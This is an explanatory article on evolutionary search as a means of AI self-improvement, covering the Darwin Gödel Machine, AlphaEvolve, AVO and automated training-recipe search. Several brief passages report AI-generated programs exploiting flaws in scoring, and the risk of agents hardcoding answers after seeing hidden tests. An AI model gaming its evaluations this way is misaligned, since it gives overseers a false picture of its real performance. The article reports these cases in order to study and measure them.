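# Evolutionary search in parallel sandboxes as a way for an AI to improve itself

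## What the method is and what it needs

Evolutionary search looks for a good design by making many imperfect ones, testing them and building on those that test well. An AI system can apply it to its own program. The system writes a batch of altered versions of itself, each version runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that resets after use), and the versions that do well on a set of test tasks become the starting point for the next batch. Most working systems of this kind date from 2025 and 2026, and most change the software around a language model but not the model itself.

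In outline:

```
archive = [the original system]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose one or more parents from the archive
    write several altered copies of them
    for each copy, in parallel:
        start a clean sandbox
        run the copy on the test tasks and record its score
    add the copies worth keeping to the archive
return the best system in the archive
```

A *variant* is an altered copy of an earlier version. The variant is the *child*, and the version it was copied from is its *parent*. A *round* is one pass through the loop. The *archive* stores earlier variants so that the search can return to them. The *proposer* is the program that chooses and writes each change. It can be a separate program or the parent itself, working on a copy of its own code. The *selection criterion* is the score or rule that determines which variants to keep. A *task evaluation*, the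 unit for measuring the amount of testing, is one attempt by one variant at one test task.

The logic comes from biology. Children differ from their parents and from each other (variation), the differences affect which of them have children (selection), and a child starts with almost everything its parent had (inheritance). Without inheritance, the loop would be repeated guessing. For example, a coding agent might gain a tool for searching through code in round 3, and its descendant in round 9 might gain an instruction to search before every edit. The instruction is useless without the tool, but nobody had to plan the two together. The tool only had to survive until round 9, either because it helped a little by itself or because the archive kept it anyway.

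### Where the variants come from

Genetic programming, the field that evolves computer programs, is decades old. For most of its history, algorithms deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code at random, with no information about what the pieces did. A single random edit breaks software less often than its reputation for brittleness suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs and found that on average 36.8% of the edited versions still passed all their tests. These edits were neutral, though. For instance, swapping the two recursive calls in a sorting routine changes the order of the work but not the output. Neutral edits are occasionally useful. The same researchers planted bugs in 11 programs, bred 5,000 neutral variants of each, and in eight of the programs found at least one variant that had lost the bug by accident,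 which is a low yield if every trial costs money.

The reputation is deserved when a change needs several edits that fit together, as most real improvements do. If each random edit had a 0.368 probability of leaving the program working, independently of the others, the program would still work after ten edits about once in 22,000 tries, and nearly all the programs that still worked would do nothing new. Code is also hard to change gradually. Slightly changing one number in a neural network usually changes its behavior slightly, but one wrong variable name can stop a program altogether.

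Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, showed how much a language model changes this. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables, then a wrong divisor. A proposer had to fix every bug in one step. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, tiny by current standards, could fix all five at once. It had learned from code changes that programmers published on GitHub, each with a message stating its purpose, so its edits resembled the coordinated edits people make.

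Results on a real program are more mixed. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) requested 1,000 edits of each type to JCodec, an open-source Java video library, and dropped any that left the code unchanged.

| Source of the edits | Edits that changed the code | Compiled | Passed all tests | Distinct edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
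| Random copy, delete, replace or swap | 967 | 227 | 91 | 80 |
| Random insertion of a break, continue or return | 860 | 295 | 166 | 161 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt with project name and format rules | 645 | 331 | 292 | 154 |
| GPT-3.5, same prompt plus an example of a good edit | 606 | 250 | 230 | 110 |

With the better of the two prompts, 45% of GPT-3.5's edits passed, against 9% for random copying and swapping. A third prompt, which supplied only the code, produced nothing usable in 1,000 attempts. But the model repeated itself, and after duplicates were removed, random insertion had produced slightly more passing edits. In a separate search for faster code, the model found more improvements, but random edits produced the largest one, saving 508 milliseconds against the model's best of 395. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its pass rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The loss of variety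 may be the more lasting finding, since repeated suggestions use up trials without adding new information.

Even so, language models made the method practical for whole AI systems. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), earlier self-modifying programs had to search huge spaces of low-level code or raw network weights. A language model can instead work from a description of what went wrong and propose a change at that level.

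### What the loop can improve

The same loop can serve quite different ends, depending on what varies.

Often the variants are candidate solutions to an outside problem, such as finding a faster algorithm. Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve evolves algorithms this way, and *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays fixed. Such a run produces a better algorithm, but it is not self-improvement, because the system that found the algorithm has not changed.

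For self-improvement, the variants have to be versions of the system itself. Ren and colleagues write an AI agent at time *t* as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ). Here θ stands for the parameters of the *base model*, the trained language model that does the reasoning. Σ stands for the *scaffold* (many authors say "harness"), which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that surround the model. A search over Σ edits text and code, which is fast, and an operator can undo a bad change by restoring a file. A search over θ means training, which takes far more computation and can alter all of the system's behavior at once. The computation required is the main reason most experiments don't change the base model.

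To count as self-improvement, a change also has to last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires the improvement to reach something that later runs reuse. If an agent revises its answer to one task until the tests pass, then starts the next task exactly as it started the first, it has improved only that answer.

They also give the clearest statement of what *recursive* self-improvement adds. Call the whole mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes the improver, I. One step of improvement is then

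Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

where X is the thing under modification and Φ is the feedback from testing. In plain self-improvement X is the agent and I is the same in every round. In the recursive form I is among the things that change, and it changes for the better. One does not follow from the other. An agent may get better at answering customers' questions, round after round, and be no better at redesigning itself.

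*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot with a fixed language model that could change only the text the model reads. Part of that text described the method for making further changes. The agent improved across tasks. It also adopted one rewrite of its own method, but over repeated runs the researchers could not establish that the new method was better than the old one.

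Coding agents seem better suited, because editing one's own scaffold is a coding task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore assume that a higher score on coding tests means a greater ability to self-modify. This assumption is reasonable but could be wrong. Their system also can't change the whole improver, since the archive and the rule for choosing parents stay as the researchers wrote them. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, conclude that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that none has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

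### From proof to test

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than the means to build one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not explain how to build the first one. In his 1987 diploma thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber made a first attempt at a mechanism by applying genetic programming to itself. One level of the search evolved programs, the level above evolved better ways of evolving programs, and so on. A later system, from 1994, modified itself and kept the changes when statistical evidence mounted that rewards came faster afterwards. Schmidhuber (2020) recounts in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn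 (1987-)* that this did not guarantee the changes were optimal, which motivated the Gödel machine.

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, introduced, is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its goal and its own initial code. The goal is a utility *u*, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment *t* to the end of its life *T*:

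u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

While the problem solver gets on with its work, the searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs of one particular statement:

u(run this rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

Once the machine has a valid proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search, so the value of doing so already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite. If the axioms are consistent, the machine cannot adopt a rewrite that is only a local improvement. The proof also covers how the rewrite affects all further rewrites, which makes the design fully recursive.

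The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, even with unlimited computing power, and a real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that the proof only needs to establish which utility is larger, not how large either one is. Doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, may be easy to justify.

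That reply works for speed-ups but does little for the changes that matter in a present-day agent. Whether a new tool for running tests will help depends on how a language model with billions of parameters responds to it and on which tasks arrive, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that. Zhang and colleagues note that a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They therefore dropped the proof and ran each new version on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In a way, they returned to the evidence-based approach of 1994, with a far better way of proposing changes.

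A test is weaker than a proof because it covers only a sample of tasks, and a version can do well on the sample by luck. This becomes more likely as the search goes on. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines this problem for agents that can keep enlarging the set of programs they might become. It finds that a gain on test data is not enough to show real improvement unless the set of reachable programs stays bounded relative to the amount of data. Otherwise, the agent can always reach another program that fits the tests and nothing else.

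*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course by replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. The method searches for changes and confirms them in separate steps. It accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough for that change's share of an error allowance covering the entire run. Stricter confirmation lets through fewer harmful changes, but it also rejects more good ones or requires more testing.

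### Four quantities

The success of any such search depends on the quality of the proposals, the number of trials, the cost of each trial, and the reliability of the selection criterion. To see how these factors interact, suppose a coding agent would solve 40% of all the tasks in its line of work, but its operator can see only test scores. The proposer writes five variants, each variant is tested on 20 tasks, and each task evaluation costs one dollar.

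| Variant | Change | True success rate | Solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds a tool for searching code | 44% | 7 |
| B | Rewords the prompt | 40% | 11 |
| C | Rewrites the file editor, with a bug | 0% | Fails to start |
| D | Reruns the tests after every edit | 46% | 10 |
| E | Stores notes on past errors | 37% | 8 |

B scored highest, although its change, a reworded prompt, had no effect. A rule that keeps only the top scorer would carry that prompt into the next round and discard the best variant. With 20 independently drawn tasks each, B would outscore D in about 29% of repetitions. With 500 tasks each, that figure falls below 3%, but the cost of testing the four variants that run rises from $80 to $2,000. More tasks would not protect against a variant that had found a way to read the answers, since it would score highest every time.

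The proposer in this example is good, since two of its five changes help. If a share *p* of proposals is helpful, the chance that *n* trials include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 92% for this round. If only one proposal in a hundred were helpful, five trials would give a 5% chance, and even odds would take 69 variants, or up to $1,380 of testing at 20 tasks each. The operator would still have to identify the helpful variant from the scores. An operator with $2,000 can test 100 variants on 20 tasks each, or four variants on 500 tasks each.

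## How a model writes a new version of itself

The share of helpful proposals depends on how the model generates them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good example to study in detail because Zhang and colleagues published its prompts and code changes, and reran the search with parts of the design removed.

### One child from start to finish

The search started from a deliberately simple coding agent with one prompt and two tools. One tool ran shell commands. The other displayed and edited only whole files, so the agent had to rewrite an entire file to change one line. The base model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024, and its weights never changed during the search.

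The test tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent has to change the project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. A new child came about as follows:

1. The search draws a parent from the archive, favoring high scorers with few working children.
2. It picks a task that the parent failed and collects the evidence: the parent's source code, the log of its attempt, the code change it submitted, the hidden tests and their results.
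3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads all this, lists possible improvements to the agent and picks one. It writes the choice up as a software issue, the kind of ticket in which a developer requests a feature. Its instructions rule out fixes that would help only with the failed task.
4. The parent receives the issue as an ordinary programming job. The code it has to change is a copy of its own.
5. The child attempts ten tasks. If it does not run, or has lost the ability to edit code, the search discards it.
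6. A working child attempts 50 more tasks, and a further 140 if it ranks among the best so far. It then enters the archive with its score.

One change in the ancestry of the best agent illustrates the scale of these edits. An agent could end its attempt with an empty code change, or with changes only to test files, neither of which fixes a bug. The child agent gained a function that lists the files an attempt has changed. If none is a source file, the program restores the project to its original state and tries again, up to a total of three attempts, with a note in the prompt about the earlier failure. This helps the agent recover from attempts that changed no source code, although the base model is no better at fixing bugs.

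o1 chose each change, and the parent only had to implement it. A parent that has become a better programmer can therefore build its successor more reliably, but it does not choose what to improve. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself. They also showed o1 the hidden tests, which could have led to agents with the answers written into their code, but they read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

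### What 80 rounds produced

The search ran for 80 rounds, each producing one child agent. The best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same base model. At the time, it was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

Most of the edits that led to the best agent were ordinary engineering. The editing tool could now show a range of lines and replace a single passage. The agent now made several attempts at a task, considered earlier attempts when making later ones, and used another model call to compare the results and pick one.

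A second search used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. A smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, attempted the exercises, while Claude still wrote the code changes. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% for the initial agent to 30.7% for the best one. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to compare agents during the search. Luck probably raised its score on that smaller set, since the 50 exercises were no easier for the initial agent, which scored 14.0% on them and 14.2% on the full benchmark.

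These scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do, though the comparisons between versions of the search are less dated. The best commercial agents already did better on SWE-bench in 2025. By late 2026, coding agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They also start out with tools for replacing a passage in a file, so a search can no longer improve them by adding such tools.

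### Which parts of the design mattered

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the search for comparison. The last column of the table is for SWE-bench.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
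| Always builds on the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

Without an archive, the search made little progress because it had no other version to return to after a bad edit. Even with an archive, it matters that the search sometimes returns to weaker agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that always builds on the top scorer would have skipped them.

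The second row shows the test of self-modification. In this run, the initial agent wrote every change using its whole-file editing tool, including changes to descendants that were much better programmers. Scores rose early and then levelled off. Only 26 of the 80 children in this run could still edit code, compared with 41 in the full design. A plausible reason is that an agent that has to retype a whole file has more chances to break something. The version without an archive had the same low yield even though its agents modified themselves, which fits this explanation because those agents never became much better than the first one.

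Three things weaken these apparently large differences. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full design, three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the other rows have no measured spread. The full SWE-bench run also cost about twice as much as the run with a fixed editor or the one without an archive, though all three had the same number of rounds. Finally, the two middle results are nearly the same, with 39.7% for self-modification with a greedy choice of parents and 39.0% for a varied choice of parents without self-modification. Each part may need the other, but with one run of each, luck could also account for some of the gap.

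### Transfer to other models and tasks

An agent can score higher without being better, for instance by making more attempts. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), researchers who want to show improvement should compare the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one, under matched conditions and on held-out tasks (tasks not used to choose variants). They should also report what got worse and what the update cost.

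The closest thing in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments is a set of transfer tests, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent from each search with a different base model or on the other benchmark.

| Where the agent evolved | Test | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
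| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent does well on this test. On Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, it came within two points of the agent evolved on that benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, it gained 40 points. The initial scaffold did no better with the newer model (19.0%, against 20.0% with the old one), so its crude tools were evidently limiting the model.

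The Polyglot agent did much worse, losing almost all of its gains with either Claude model, so most of what the search had found was specific to o3-mini. Replacing the base model would have been simpler than searching and slightly more effective. The initial agent scored 32.0% on the full benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), compared with 30.7% after 80 rounds of search with o3-mini.

None of these tests controls for the amount of computation. The best SWE-bench agent may attempt a task several times before submitting an answer, while the initial agent attempts it once, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger agents cost more to run. Some of the gain therefore comes from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison would give the initial agent the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing between them.

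### Other ways to write a variant

In the simplest method, the proposer is a single model call. The search puts one or more earlier programs into a prompt, and the model returns a new program without having run it. The reply can be a complete program or a list of edits. Complete programs seem to work well when the program is short. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that often works by edits, with two very simple methods that always wrote whole programs. Each method could write 50 programs for each of ten optimization problems, and both simple methods won on eight of the ten. The reason may be ShinkaEvolve's use of edits or its sequential search, which can get stuck on a poor path, but the experiment does not separate the two. Edits can work better in a codebase with many files, as the Darwin Gödel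 Machine's switch to partial edits suggests.

At the other extreme, the proposer is a full agent that reads, edits, tests and repairs before it submits anything. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, write the usual method as

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P))

where P is the set of earlier programs with their scores. A fixed rule samples parents from P, and the model only generates. In their own method, a single agent takes over both steps:

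Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f)

K is a library of reference documents, and f is the scoring function, which the agent can run at any time. The paper applies AVO to GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked unaided for seven days on attention, a central operation in language models. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions, each correct and at least as fast as the best before it. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, the chipmaker NVIDIA's own library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source kernel.

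The largest single gain that Chen and colleagues analyze shows why testing along the way helps. The kernel regularly checked whether it needed to rescale its running result, and the check made groups of threads wait for each other. The agent removed the check by making the kernel always compute a scaling factor and use 1 when no rescaling is necessary. This made it safe to replace a slow memory operation with a faster one. Together the two changes sped up one form of attention by 8.1%. Random mutation almost never finds edits that have to fit together like these.

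Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three earlier search systems on three other kernel tasks. They gave AVO about 11 hours per task, as much time as the slowest of those systems had needed. AVO beat the best of the three by 22% to 39%, or about 31% on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to having a full agent. However, an agent that reads and debugs continuously may use far more tokens in an hour than a search that sends one prompt at a time, so AVO may also have had more resources.

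AVO was also tested with individual components switched off. One component detects when the agent has stalled and suggests new directions. Without it, the running time of one kernel was 34.57 microseconds instead of 18.39. In a separate test without the reference documents, it was 18.84. The agent stalled when it fixed one compilation error only to uncover the next, or when it alternated between a fast version that gave wrong results and a correct one that was slow.

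In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the proposer is already an agent, since the parent can run commands while it edits. But the parent gets its child's score only after finishing the edit. AVO's agent can run the full test as often as it likes, and timing a kernel is quick. Doing the same for a coding agent would take a lot of computing time, because each score requires dozens of task evaluations. A quicker check would be for the parent to start its child and have it edit one file before submitting it. About half of all children failed, and this check could catch many of those failures.

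A third way to produce variants is to combine parents, for example by having a language model read two programs and write a new one that uses ideas from each. Chen and colleagues ran eight AVO searches for 32 hours in isolation, then eight more that shared their kernels and measurements every four hours. On three tasks, the best kernel from the sharing group was 4.0%, 5.7% and 12.6% faster than the best from the isolated group. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that some of what one search finds is useful to another, at least for kernels.

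### Which edits bring gains

A final score doesn't show what the search changed to reach it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs of four evolutionary systems with five language models. The evolved programs solved mathematical and programming-contest problems, so the results concern candidate solutions, not agents. A language model labeled more than 10,000 edits using nine types, often assigning several types to one edit.

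| Type of edit | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes one number that controls a search |
| Local refinement | Adds a bonus to an existing scoring rule |
| Architectural change | Replaces a scan of many options with a direct rule |
| Composition | Adds a new kind of move to an existing search |
| Efficiency | Replaces a full sort with a partial one |
| Bug fix | Checks whether a helper function has failed |
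| Pruning | Deletes the last phase of an optimization |
| Refactor | Moves a definition without changing behavior |
| External dependency | Brings in a library for numerical optimization |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, the odds of a higher score for edits with a given label divided by the odds for edits without it. The ratio was 1.55 for architectural changes, 1.61 for efficiency and 3.58 for external dependencies. The figure for external dependencies is the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 edits and this was the only type for which the model's labels didn't match a human checker's. Tuning was still useful, and was about 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new record as among all edits.

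Much of this tuning did not need a language model. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard optimization method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole evolutionary run. In the most extreme case, the run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning an intermediate program produced a score of 0.886.

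The searches also kept re-adding code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same ancestry had deleted, usually about five rounds before. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A proposer that could see what its ancestors had deleted, and why, might avoid some of this. Each search ran for 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contest problems, so most of the budget went into branches that did not produce the winning program.

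An agent's scaffold has fewer numbers to tune than a numerical optimizer does. The retry edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine sets a limit of three attempts, but its useful part is the check on the submitted files, which is closer to composition than to numerical tuning. Such tuning probably explains less of the gain in agent scaffolds than it does in mathematics.

### Comparison with independent sampling

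If winning programs are so few edits from the starting program, the search may not need generations. The obvious alternative is independent sampling, which asks the model for a complete program many times, each time from the task description alone, and keeps the best. Nothing carries over between attempts, so any advantage evolution has over this baseline comes from inheritance and selection.

The comparison between evolution and independent sampling depends on whether both methods get the same number of programs or the same number of tokens. Researchers usually allow the same number of programs, but an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some of its predecessors, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference over 600 runs of three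 evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. When both approaches used the same number of tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, slightly behind in one, and ahead by 23% to 28% in the other three.

All three large gains came from one task, the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good solution to this problem kept improving it for a long time. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was nearly as good as an edit and used far fewer resources.

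Counting tokens instead of programs explains only a small part of the result, although the title emphasizes tokens. Evolution's average advantage fell from 9% at equal numbers of programs to 7% at equal tokens. Disqualifying programs that had exploited a flaw in the scoring changed the result much more. One of them had appeared to be five times as good as the best sample. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, while those of independent sampling had nearly stopped, so a longer comparison might have widened the gap.

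Results from single runs need particular caution. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same three methods by their expected best score from one run and from 40. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that came last with one run came first with 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied between methods. On a scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with four runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds.

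Gideoni and colleagues tested independent sampling on more kinds of problem. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly richer method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, matched or beat it on six. That method has inheritance but no selection by score, so selection seems to have contributed little. How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. After the researchers reformulated one of the nine problems, every method found a better answer than any had found before. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached a known result in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them.

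Independent sampling is not always enough. In ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each, it matched or beat AIDE (an evolutionary system for such competitions) in two, while the richer method did so in six.

One of their experiments tested agent scaffolds, the subject of most self-improvement work. Each method designed a scaffold for answering competition mathematics questions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and an earlier evolutionary system, ADAS, up to 90. When the researchers retested the winners ten times, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the sampled one with a probability of 0.49, so the two were about equal. All the winners did worse than a simple scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck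 on a small test. When independent sampling retested the most promising fifth of its scaffolds before choosing one, it found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

For scaffolds, it is reasonable to compare methods at equal numbers of tested variants, because running the tests costs much more than writing the code. Evolution showed no advantage in that comparison. But these scaffolds were short programs for a single kind of question, which a model can write in one go. A coding agent has many files and many places to go wrong, so it may be more like the Heilbronn problem, where repeated improvement helps.

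The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments do not show whether building on earlier children improved the final score. All the versions that Zhang and colleagues ran could do this, and none simply made 80 separate changes to the initial agent and kept the best. Such a baseline would probably do poorly if each child received only one improvement, since the best agent combined several. A stronger baseline would be to prompt a model 80 times for a complete redesign, including the initial agent's failure logs each time. If the best redesign also solved half of the SWE-bench tasks, the archive and the generations would have added nothing to the final score.

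## Searching over training code and model weights

A search over scaffolds can only make better use of an existing model. To change the model itself, a search has to vary its training code or its weights, and testing then takes more compute. Timing low-level code can take seconds, while even a small training experiment takes minutes or hours. One altered set of weights is quick to test, but finding a useful improvement usually takes thousands of tests.

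### Low-level computing code

Kernels, such as the attention kernels that AVO sped up, take the least compute to search over. A faster kernel gives practically the same results, so it doesn't make the model more capable, but training or running the model costs less. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this kind of work in production, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain how in *AlphaEvolve*.

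To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve generates each new version with a single model call. The prompt contains a parent program and a few others from AlphaEvolve's database, with their scores. The model replies with edits, each of which gives a passage to find and its replacement.

In 2025, the proposer was a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast enough to generate many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which generated fewer but better ones. Automatic evaluators run each child program on small, easy tests first, and run the harder tests only if it does well. Evaluating a single program can take about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

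The database combines two older techniques for keeping a population varied. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind instead of the best overall. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a kind might be a range of program lengths or a level of complexity, so a short program does not have to beat a long one to survive.

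AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts. A language model suggests new instructions, and a second database stores them, so one part of the improver can change during a run, although the evaluators stay fixed.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that powers it. To multiply two large matrices, a chip cuts them into tiles that fit in its fast memory. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size, using running time on Google's TPU chips as the score. Engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, then used half for the search and half for testing. The matrix multiplication kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

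A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than about 5%. To save much more, the search would have to speed up many other components.

AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup of an attention kernel used to run a model, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, although the standard design tools found the same saving independently.

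Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Such a large gain probably means the original code left a lot of room for improvement. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

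AlphaEvolve also provides some evidence that building on earlier generations helps. Novikov and colleagues compared the full system on two mathematical tasks with a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. The full system did clearly better with the same computing budget. This is a weak baseline, though, because each program that version produced had only one set of edits, while the improvements to the program that found faster ways to multiply matrices took 15 successive mutations.

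### Training recipes

A training recipe is the code and settings that determine how a model learns, including its architecture, the size of each batch of text and the learning rate. The only sure way to score a new recipe is to train a model with it, so most searches use very small models and short training runs.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularized this approach in early 2026 with a project called autoresearch. A coding agent edits a training script of about 630 lines (*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, 2026). The script trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, then measures its loss on unseen text in bits per byte (lower is better). If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

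In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that the agent lowered the loss by 2.82% in one session of ten and a half hours. Halving the batch size produced the largest single gain.

This is evolutionary search in its simplest form, with one child at a time and no archive beyond the current best script. The Darwin Gödel Machine did badly without an archive, but its agents could lose the ability to edit code. Autoresearch avoids that risk because its agent doesn't edit itself. Karpathy told followers that the next step was many agents working in parallel, more like a research community than a single PhD student, according to Fortune (2026).

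Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, built such a system. Each agent specialized in one area, such as architecture or data, and all of them drew on a shared log of earlier trials, including the failures. They worked on three tasks:

| Task | Measure | Start | Best | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
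| Parameter Golf: train a 16 MB language model in 10 minutes on 8 GPUs | Bits per byte, lower is better | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model in a fixed time | Score on a set of language tasks, higher is better | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | Seconds, lower is better | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials set a new best score. Another 592 ran properly without improving on it, and the remaining 560 crashed, broke a size or time limit, or missed the accuracy target. Gains also slowed quickly. On Parameter Golf, the first 200 trials lowered the loss by 0.73%, and the next 700 brought the total reduction to only 0.81%.

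The large gain on NanoChat-D12 came partly from fixing a speed problem. One agent found that the attention code was using a slow routine and switched to a faster one, and later trials used the time saved to train on more text. A recipe already tuned for those GPUs might have improved much less. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their agents combined known techniques and invented nothing as new as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

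The log seems to have been valuable. In a control run of 200 Parameter Golf trials without it, the agents found three improvements instead of 16 and lowered the loss by 0.33%, less than half as much as with the log. A single agent with the log lowered the loss by 0.52%. Each figure comes from one run, but the log's advantage is larger than the differences between ways of organizing the agents.

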